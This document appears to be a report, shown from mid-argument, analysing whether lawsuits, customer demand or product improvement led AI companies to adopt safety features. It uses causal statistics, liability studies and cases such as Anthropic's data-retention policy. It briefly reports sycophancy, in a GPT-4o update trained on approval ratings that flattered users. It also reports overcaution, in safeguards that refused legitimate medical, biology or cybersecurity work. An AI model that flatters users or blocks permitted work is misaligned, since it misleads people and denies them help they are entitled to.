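The lowest possible p-value falls as more companies are sued, until half of them have been sued, and then it rises. If families had sued three of the six companies, there would be 20 ways to choose the three, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.05. If they had sued five, there would be only six ways to choose the one left unsued, and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.17, the same as with one sued company.

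### Which companies get sued

Comparing more companies would still leave the number of teenage users as a confounder, since it affects both lawsuits and safeguards. OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission. But OpenAI has so many users that it might have added safeguards faster than its rivals even if it had not been sued.

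Companies with weak safeguards may also attract lawsuits, and they have more safeguards left to add. The Journal's *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* noted that Meta already had parental controls on teenagers' accounts. A count of new features would therefore show OpenAI changing more than Meta, even if OpenAI was only catching up.

Products also differ in ways that make some safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be adults, so it has little reason to build parental controls. Having few features for teenagers doesn't mean that the company ignores pressure.

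The table shows how little information with known dates is available for a comparison. "Unknown" means that the date or feature has not been established, so the company may still have the feature.

| Product | Minimum age | Controls for parents | Software to identify minors | Suit over a user's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13 | September 2025 | Announced September 2025 | August 2025 |
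| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chats since November 2025 | March 2025 | Announced 2025 | October 2024 |
| Meta AI | 13 | On teenagers' accounts by September 2025; start date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini (Google) | 13, except on supervised accounts | Yes; start date unknown | Unknown | March 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 18 | Unknown | Announced; date unknown | Unknown |
| Grok (xAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
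| Replika and Nomi (companion apps) | Adults only | Unknown | None described in their policies | Unknown |

The best evidence is for OpenAI. Internet Safety 101's *AI Assistants quick guide*, dated 4 September 2025, recorded that ChatGPT had no parental controls. They launched 25 days later. OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* dates the launch of Character.AI's "parental insights" to March 2025, about five months after Garcia sued and three months after the company announced parental controls.

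There is less evidence about the other companies. Google's Family Link lets parents turn Gemini on or off, according to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), but this doesn't show when Google added the setting. The Hans India's *OpenAI, Anthropic Roll Out New Safeguards to Protect Teen Chatbot Users* reports that Anthropic was introducing ways to detect underage users. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of companion apps' policies, found that Replika and Nomi say they are for adults but don't describe how they would detect children or keep them out.

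OpenAI and Character.AI are the only companies with known dates for both a lawsuit and parental controls. No company that hasn't been sued has a complete enough record to compare with theirs. A researcher who took missing data to mean that a company had done nothing would find that the sued companies had done far more, but the difference would mostly reflect the attention reporters pay to companies in court.

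Sorting companies into "sued" and "unsued" is difficult. Google was sued over Gemini in March 2026, but it had already agreed to settle families' suits alongside Character.AI. State attorneys general had been suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram since 2023. A researcher could count either company as sued or unsued in 2025, and with so few companies, that choice could determine the result.

#### Testing the chatbots instead

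Tests of how chatbots behave avoid some of these problems, because researchers can run the same test on products with different age limits and settings. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluated 18 chatbots in mental health conversations with teenagers. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26.5% of the checks on acute harm and safeguarding, compared with 52.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, even though Anthropic would score poorly on a count of features for teenagers. Adding a prompt about teenage users reduced Claude's failure rate to 10.5%, so at least some improvement is possible without a new model.

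Researchers can also test old models alongside new ones to find out how a chatbot behaved before a lawsuit, if the company still offers the old model. In *SAFE-Teen*, Grok 4.5 failed 50% of the checks on acute harm and Grok 4.7 failed 44.4%. With around 200 checks on each model, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. But a larger test could compare the change between two models at a sued company with the change at an unsued one, without researchers having to decide what counts as a safety feature.

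### The probability of necessity

The aspirin example put limits on the chance that the drug caused one patient's recovery. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. For safety features, it is the chance that a company that was sued and adopted a feature would not have adopted it without the lawsuit.

Suppose families sue six companies and five of them adopt parental controls. Three of six companies that were not sued also adopt them. If companies were sued effectively at random, about three of the six sued companies would have adopted the controls without being sued.

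Five of the six sued companies adopted the safety features. If the three that would have adopted them without a suit are all among those five, the other two adopted because of the suits, and the probability of necessity is 2/5, or 0.40. But one of the three might be the sued company that didn't adopt, perhaps because its lawyers wanted nothing changed during the case. Then only two of the five would have adopted anyway, and the probability is 3/5, or 0.60. This is the maximum, because only one sued company didn't adopt.

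Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same limits. Let *p* be the share of sued companies that adopt the feature and *q* the share of unsued ones. If *p* is at least as large as *q*, the probability of necessity, PN, lies in the range

(*p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)/*p*.

With *p* = 5/6 and *q* = 3/6, the probability is between 0.40 and 0.60. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, as in the aspirin example. If lawsuits never stopped a company from adopting a feature, the probability would be exactly 0.40.

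These limits are only correct if the two adoption rates are exact, and 12 companies are too few to estimate the rates precisely. If lawsuits had no effect and eight of the 12 companies were going to adopt the controls anyway, there would still be about a 27% chance that at least five of those eight were among the six sued companies.

The larger problem is that companies aren't sued at random, so the unsued companies don't show what the sued ones would have done without the lawsuits. The answer changes a great deal with different assumptions about the six sued companies.

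| Sued companies that would have adopted without the suits | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 3 of 6 (suits as good as random) | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 5 of 6 | 0 to 0.20 |

Sued companies may have more teenage users, which would put them in the lower rows, or they may care less about safety, which could be why families sued them and would put them in the top row. Tian and Pearl show that when the cause isn't randomly assigned and we have only observed rates, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that lawsuits never discourage companies from launching a feature doesn't narrow this range.

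### What lawsuits did to other industries

Economists have studied lawsuits over dangerous products for decades. Most of their studies measure R&D spending or the number of new products, not safety features, but they cover many more companies than the AI lawsuits do.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s. At the average cost, liability increased research and development relative to company size by 15%. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. The effect was greater on research into products than into manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would lead to fewer lawsuits.

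Viscusi and Moore compared companies at one point in time instead of following them before and after a change. Companies that invent more products might face higher liability costs because new products are riskier. That would produce the same pattern even if liability didn't cause any research.

#### Medical implants

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) has a more convincing comparison because the pressure came from outside the companies it studied. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued suppliers. Companies that sold materials for any kind of implant now had reason to fear lawsuits, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

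Galasso and Luo used difference-in-differences to compare patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the companies they studied had not made the products that failed. The two groups of patents followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices.

They also tested whether implant patents fell because patients had become afraid of implants. Foreign implant makers sold to some of the same patients but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. If patients' fear explained the fall, foreign companies' implant patents should have fallen as much as American companies' did. American companies' patents fell significantly more, which points to the loss of suppliers.

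In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most such lawsuits, and implant patents began a gradual recovery four or five years later. DuPont's own innovation in polymers had not suffered, probably because implants were a small part of its business. A large supplier could avoid the risk without losing much business by dropping a few customers, but those customers had no other supplier.

#### Companies that patients sued directly

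The closest study to a comparison of sued and unsued AI companies is Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass lawsuits over their products. They divided each company's business into narrow categories, such as a particular type of hip implant, so they could compare a category under litigation with the same company's other categories and with other companies.

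In years without active litigation, the companies had a 37% chance of applying to introduce a new device in the categories that were at some point the subject of a lawsuit. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. It recovered from around the second year after the cases ended. There was no sign of a decline before the lawsuits began, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

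Lawsuits might still have been more common in categories that were already in trouble, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in lawsuit risk that were closer to random. Between 1999 and 2019, American regulators kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of their public database, mostly because the reports were in a different format. Lawyers use the public database to find cases, and categories with more public reports attracted more lawsuits, but hidden reports had no such effect. Two devices with equally bad records could therefore face different risks of a lawsuit, depending on how many of their reports were public. Using only these differences, Galasso and Luo again found that lawsuits reduced new products, by more than in their main estimate.

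Rivals selling the same kind of device also introduced fewer new products, but their fall was about half as large as the defendants'. A researcher who compared defendants only with these rivals would subtract the rivals' 20% fall from the defendants' 40% fall and miss half the effect. Galasso and Luo could detect the effect on rivals because they also had data on hundreds of device categories unaffected by lawsuits.

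The new devices that did appear seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during litigation, and a smaller share still for those introduced afterward. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, and doctors might have stopped using the types of device involved in the lawsuits on their sickest patients. But the companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which is harder to explain by a change in what doctors did.

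### What carries over to chatbots

The 40% fall was in new devices, which need an application to regulators. An AI company can change a setting much more quickly, so the figure does not predict how lawsuits would affect AI safety features. The nearest equivalent to a new device is a new chatbot, a new set of characters or a new mode for teenagers. A study of AI companies should count new products separately from safeguards, because a lawsuit could reduce one and increase the other.

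The reasons that device companies held back may apply to AI companies. Galasso and Luo's industry contacts confirmed that defendants worry about lawyers using a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. The rules of evidence reduce that risk but don't remove it. If some AI companies also delay changes for this reason, lawsuits sometimes prevent features, and we can only give a range for the probability of necessity in the earlier example instead of exactly 0.40.

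Researchers could apply the product-category approach to AI by comparing OpenAI's safeguards on the subject of a lawsuit with its safeguards on subjects that no lawsuit has mentioned, rather than comparing OpenAI with Meta. Both sets of safeguards would have the same managers, users and budget. The device companies showed no decline in categories outside the lawsuits, so spillovers might affect this comparison less. But moving engineers from one set of safeguards to the other would still distort it.

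The implant study suggests that suppliers of AI models might also withdraw. Many small companies build toys, tutors and companion apps on models they buy from a large AI company. If a family could sue the supplier when a small company goes bankrupt, the supplier might refuse to sell to anyone who makes products for children. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen, because its harms are hard to predict and many of its inventors are start-ups.

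An AI company can also withdraw from part of its market, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chats for minors. Whether this makes teenagers safer depends on where they go next. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that they may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and cites the popularity of apps that allow romantic role-play. The warning supports the group's case that Congress should impose duties on every company, which would make moving less attractive. But the possibility is real, and counting only the sued company's features would miss it.

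In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed its bankruptcy on high development costs. The lawsuits may have contributed, but neither explanation shows how much. On 2 December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for its consumer platform, which would keep operating, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

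A bankruptcy like this can distort a comparison between companies. If researchers drop Character.AI from their data after 2026, they will lose one of the few companies with a long record of lawsuits, and the sued companies that remain will be those that could afford their lawsuits. If researchers keep it and the new owner changes the rules for minors, they will have to decide whether the lawsuits or the sale caused the change.

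## Did customers demand the feature, or did it simply make a better product?

Customers can pressure an AI company by refusing to buy a chatbot that lacks a certain safeguard. But companies also improve their products without being asked, and many safety features make a product better. A chatbot that invents fewer facts, for example, is both safer and more useful.

Both explanations are commercial, since companies improve their products to win customers. Suppose no customer had asked for the feature or withheld money over it. If the feature would then have come later, worked differently or never existed, customers' demands had an effect. Otherwise, it was ordinary product improvement.

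### From a buyer's requirement to a launch

A business customer's demand usually reaches a product in four steps. A buyer sets a requirement, such as a log of everything its employees ask the chatbot. The supplier can't meet it, so the sale is lost or delayed. The supplier's sales staff ask the product team for the feature, and the product team releases it. No single kind of record covers all four steps.

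| Step | Where a researcher can observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sets a requirement | Procurement questionnaires, draft contracts, surveys | Buyers may ask for things they would happily do without |
| The supplier loses or waits for a sale | Sales records, data on business spending, reports to investors | Buyers may give a polite reason instead of the real one |
| Sales staff ask for the feature | Internal messages, planning records, interviews | Staff may cite a customer to support something they already wanted |
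| The company releases the feature | Release notes, help pages, news reports | The date shows nothing about the reason |

A procurement questionnaire is a list of questions that a large organisation sends to suppliers before it buys. It is good evidence of the first step if it predates the feature. But buyers also copy requirements from products they already know. If one supplier launches audit logs in March and hospitals start to require them in June, their requirement can't have caused that launch, though it might cause a rival to add them in September.

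The lost sale is the hardest step to see from outside, and customer demand can easily fail to lead to a new feature at this step. If a buyer chooses a rival without saying why, the supplier may never learn why it lost the sale, and so has no reason to build the feature.

### Surveys of business buyers

Surveys mostly cover the first step. In the first half of 2026, the analyst firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. According to its *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as their "top" challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. The figures add up to 108%, so some respondents must have named both as "top" challenges.

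The 55% figure also doesn't separate safety from quality. A law firm that worries about invented court cases wants both protection from harm and a product that works.

Trout and colleagues cite three other surveys in their report on AI insurance. In one, about 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". In another, over 90% wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI. In the third, only one business in five had a mature system for governing AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.

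These results measure different strengths of demand, and none of them measures the strongest kinds.

| What the buyer does | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Calls a safety problem important | 55% for reliability, 53% for privacy and security |
| Slows its own use of AI | About 60% |
| Pays more for a safer product | None; over 90% want insurance, but no price is attached |
| Switches supplier over safety | None |
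| Refuses to buy | None |

A business gives something up when it slows its use of AI, so the 60% is better evidence of real concern than the 55%. But it can do that without telling the supplier why. Wanting insurance is even weaker evidence, because insurance pays for losses rather than preventing them, and a business with good cover might even care less about safeguards.

Customers threaten to switch suppliers over price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, who described the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models as "existential". A threat to leave over safety carries less weight if customers have few alternatives, and Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers of AI models account for over 80% of deployments.

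The share of buyers who call a feature important can also be a poor measure of the pressure on a supplier to offer it. Suppose 90 of a supplier's 100 customers call audit logs important, but only five would leave without them. If those five provide 30% of the revenue, they put more pressure on the supplier than the other 85.

### Trading safety against price

A choice experiment makes people give up some things to get others, whereas a survey lets them call everything important. Researchers offer each person a series of choices between products that differ in several ways, such as price, speed and safeguards, and infer from the choices how much each difference matters to them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applies this method to ethical principles for AI, explains that the method assumes people choose whichever option gives them the most "utility", or value.

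Suppose the choices imply that a chatbot subscription loses 0.1 units of value for each extra dollar a month, and gains 0.5 units if nobody at the company can read the user's conversations. The safeguard is then worth

0.5 ÷ 0.1 = $5 a month.

The same numbers predict how many people would buy it. In the most common version of the model, the share who choose plan A over plan B is

1/(1 + exp(−(*V*ᴀ − *V*ʙ))),

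where *V*ᴀ and *V*ʙ are the values of the two plans. If the private plan costs $5 more, the values are equal and half of people choose it. At $10 more, its value is lower by 0.5 and about 38% choose it.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers based the scenarios on tasks each person actually used AI for, because somebody might accept human review of a recipe but not of a medical question. Allowing people to choose neither plan lets researchers estimate how many would refuse to buy at all.

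Imaginary choices are easier to make than real ones, so *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) had people bid for protection. Its subjects used an AI shopping service that might have poor data security, and could then bid between 0 and 30 units for a label that would reveal which systems were insecure. A higher bid gave a better chance of getting the label. In auctions like this, a random draw usually sets the price, and subjects pay that price if they bid at least as much. Their best strategy is to bid what they think the label is worth, because bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks missing a bargain.

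Both experiments are about individuals and their data. A bank's purchase involves lawyers, security staff and a budget committee, any of whom may be able to stop it. An experiment with procurement managers would be more relevant, especially if one of the options lacked a safeguard that the bank's rules required. If managers never chose that option at any price, the safeguard would be a condition of sale, and calculating a price for it would make no sense.

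### Anthropic's data retention rule

The clearest recent example of customers changing a safety feature is Anthropic's revision of its data retention policy. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its new Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic wanted the records to help defend against misuse and "complex and novel" cyberattacks, and said it would not train models on them.

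Anthropic's data retention requirement was itself a safety feature. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and Anthropic had argued that it needed to analyse activity across requests to detect this. But many regulated businesses wanted zero data retention, under which the supplier checks each request and then discards it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models because of privacy requirements.

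On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in customer-controlled cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send any warning to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it.

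Some evidence supports each step from customer demand to launch. Regulated firms had a requirement that kept them from buying. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company worked with more than 100 customers. Anthropic then released the feature in the autumn.

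Anthropic's statements alone would be weak evidence, because crediting customers makes a company look attentive and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The change of policy is more convincing, because Anthropic had defended the 30-day rule as a security measure and would have had little reason to replace it after about three months if customers had been content.

Competition may have contributed. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic could have started work only then, because the hundreds of hours, spread over more than 100 customers, come to just a few hours each. Competition and customer demand are compatible explanations, since a bank's threat to leave is more credible when another supplier already offers what it wants.

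Privacy law also played a part, because some customers' own legal duties, such as those under the EU's data protection regulation, prevented them from accepting the 30-day rule. For Anthropic this was still commercial pressure, because refusing meant losing sales. But crediting only the customers would leave out the law behind some of their demands, which is the opposite mistake to treating a law and the incident that prompted it as rival causes.

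Customers influenced the safeguard's form more than Anthropic's decision to create it. They had not asked Anthropic to look for misuse across many requests, though doing so helped some of them, because criminals had stolen business customers' login details. They wanted Anthropic to stop holding their data. While they waited for the new system, eligible customers received zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, so Anthropic could monitor them less than before. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November, 83 days after the announcement, that business customers could now keep the records on their own servers. The new safety feature replaced a stricter one, which a list of launches would not show.

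When a company offers a feature to paying organisations first, as Anthropic did here, researchers sometimes treat that as evidence of customer demand, but it is weak evidence for some features. A company would offer administrator controls to organisations first whatever its reasons, because individual subscribers have no administrator. Limits on data retention are more informative, because individuals could use them too. A company that reserves these limits for organisations probably expects the limits to win business.

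### Insurers and investors

Insurers could create demand by refusing to cover businesses that use AI without certain safeguards. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about safeguards and require tests before selling cover. But most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. If safeguards don't change a business's premium, insurance gives it no reason to ask its supplier for them. Insurers' conditions are therefore unlikely to explain many of the features AI companies have launched so far.

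That could change as insurers begin to exclude AI from their policies, because a business that bears its own losses has more reason to want a safer product. A researcher could check whether particular safeguards appear on insurers' application forms before suppliers add them. It would help if the forms were specific, because a question about "adequate controls" could match almost any launch.

Filings to investors can show whether a company thinks safety affects its sales. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that its dispute with the US defence department could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warned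 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from an AI catastrophe.

These warnings are weak evidence that customers have left. Shareholders can sue a company that fails to mention a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong.

The data retention rule is closer to a known loss of sales. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company discussed the rule's problems in its prospectus. He lists the rule as one possible reason for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and the time of year. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, but those totals don't show how many sales were lost because of the rule.

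Anthropic also has a reason to build safeguards that doesn't depend on customers. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. Investors may prefer to hear that safety attracts customers than that the company would pursue it at a loss. If Mowshowitz is right, a researcher who relied on the prospectus would overstate the role of commercial motives.

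### When safety and quality point the same way

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. The withdrawal is hard to classify because almost every explanation fits it. Users complained, so OpenAI may have been responding to customer demand. Constant praise is also irritating and makes advice less useful, so OpenAI may have been simply improving the product. There was a safety reason too, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage delusions or reckless decisions.

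OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The New York Times investigation found that OpenAI's staff already thought the model too eager to please, so the main change between the two dates was that the public had used it and objected. This timing is good evidence that complaints caused OpenAI to withdraw the update when it did, though it might have reached the same decision more slowly from its own data.

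Users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI said on 2 May that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. People had also returned to ChatGPT more often in tests of the update. Customer demand could therefore explain the flattering update if measured by ratings and visits, or its withdrawal if measured by complaints. Researchers who attribute a feature to demand should choose the measure before looking at the result.

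### When a method first works

Companies sometimes launch a safety feature because a technical advance has just made it possible. Customers may have asked for it for years, but the advance, rather than their latest request, prompts the launch.

Researchers can compare when customers started asking for the feature, when the method first worked well enough, and when the company launched the feature. For a July 2026 launch, if customers had asked in 2023 but the method first worked in June 2026, the technical advance explains the timing. If the method had worked since 2023 and customers started asking in June 2026, demand is the better explanation.

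Demand may still have been necessary in the first case. Write *Y*(*d*, *m*) for whether the feature launches, where *d* is 1 if customers demand it and *m* is 1 if the method works. If the company needs both,

*Y*(1, 1) = 1, but *Y*(1, 0) = *Y*(0, 1) = *Y*(0, 0) = 0.

In this case, removing either cause prevents the launch, so each counts fully as a cause under the counterfactual test. This is the reverse of overdetermination, where either cause alone would have been enough.

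In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, detecting misuse automatically, with no one at Anthropic reading the warnings, is more likely to have needed recent work than storage. Cloud companies have let customers hold their own encryption keys for years, so storage was probably not the obstacle. OpenAI's similar system came out within weeks, which fits equally well with a technical advance at both companies and with pressure on both from the same banks. A researcher would need test results from earlier in 2026 to tell which explanation is right. If Anthropic's detection already worked in June, the company could have offered the new system with Fable 5, and the delay would suggest that it had not expected customers to object so strongly.

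### Features that make the product worse

A safety feature that loses users or revenue is hard to explain as ordinary product improvement. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is one example. OpenAI provided another on the same day that Anthropic announced its new safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, and warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse.

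The restrictions made the product less capable and less convenient for most customers, so they don't look like an improvement or something those customers requested. OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the company may have imposed the restrictions because it feared an attack, a lawsuit or a reaction from government.

This test works only if the loss is lasting, because companies often accept a short-term loss to improve a product, as when they take a service offline to repair it. A safeguard that annoys users in its first month may help a company keep them for years if it prevents a scandal.

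Features that make the product neither better nor worse are also informative. Audit logs, for example, don't change a chatbot's answers, so if a supplier builds them, somebody probably required them, perhaps a buyer's compliance department or a regulator.

Researchers can also compare suppliers whose customers asked for a feature with those whose customers did not. Suppose hospitals ask for a tool that removes patients' names from prompts. If only the suppliers that sell to hospitals add it, demand is a good explanation. If companies that make homework tutors add a similar tool in the same month, a shared technical advance or imitation becomes more likely. This method has the same weakness as comparing sued companies with unsued ones, because the tutoring companies may have copied a feature that other suppliers built because hospitals asked for it.

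### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Customers had also complained that Anthropic's models refused too many legitimate requests. With its September release, the company said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity.

Whether this made the models less safe depends on which interventions were removed. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 1,000 medical or biology questions, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were dangerous. After an 85% cut, they would stop 150. If those 150 include all 100 dangerous questions, the safeguards have become more accurate and the product is better for nearly everyone. If the cut fell equally on both kinds, the safeguards now stop only 15 of the 100 dangerous questions, and the product is more convenient but less safe. The 85% figure is the same in both cases, but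 a test on known dangerous requests before and after the change would show which one occurred.

The most serious demand for fewer safeguards came from the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the dates from a court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department later ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

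The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed partly about whether Anthropic's restrictions made the product better. Hegseth argued that they could compromise military operations, and the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

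The Pentagon was acting as both a buyer and a government. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a federal judge in San Francisco distinguished between these roles in August. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it could not punish the company by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it. Buying elsewhere is commercial pressure, while punishing the company through its contractors is closer to regulation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

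Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has a reason to give a high figure, because it is asking courts to undo the harm, but even a much smaller loss would make its refusal expensive. This is strong evidence that Anthropic kept the two restrictions for some reason other than this customer's wishes. The reason might have been its principles, or the reaction it expected from its staff and other customers.

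The earlier loosening of terms is more likely to have been a response to demand, because national security agencies have uses for AI that ordinary terms may forbid. A researcher who studied only launches would miss both events, because the loosening removed part of a safeguard and Anthropic's refusal to remove the rest produced nothing new to record.
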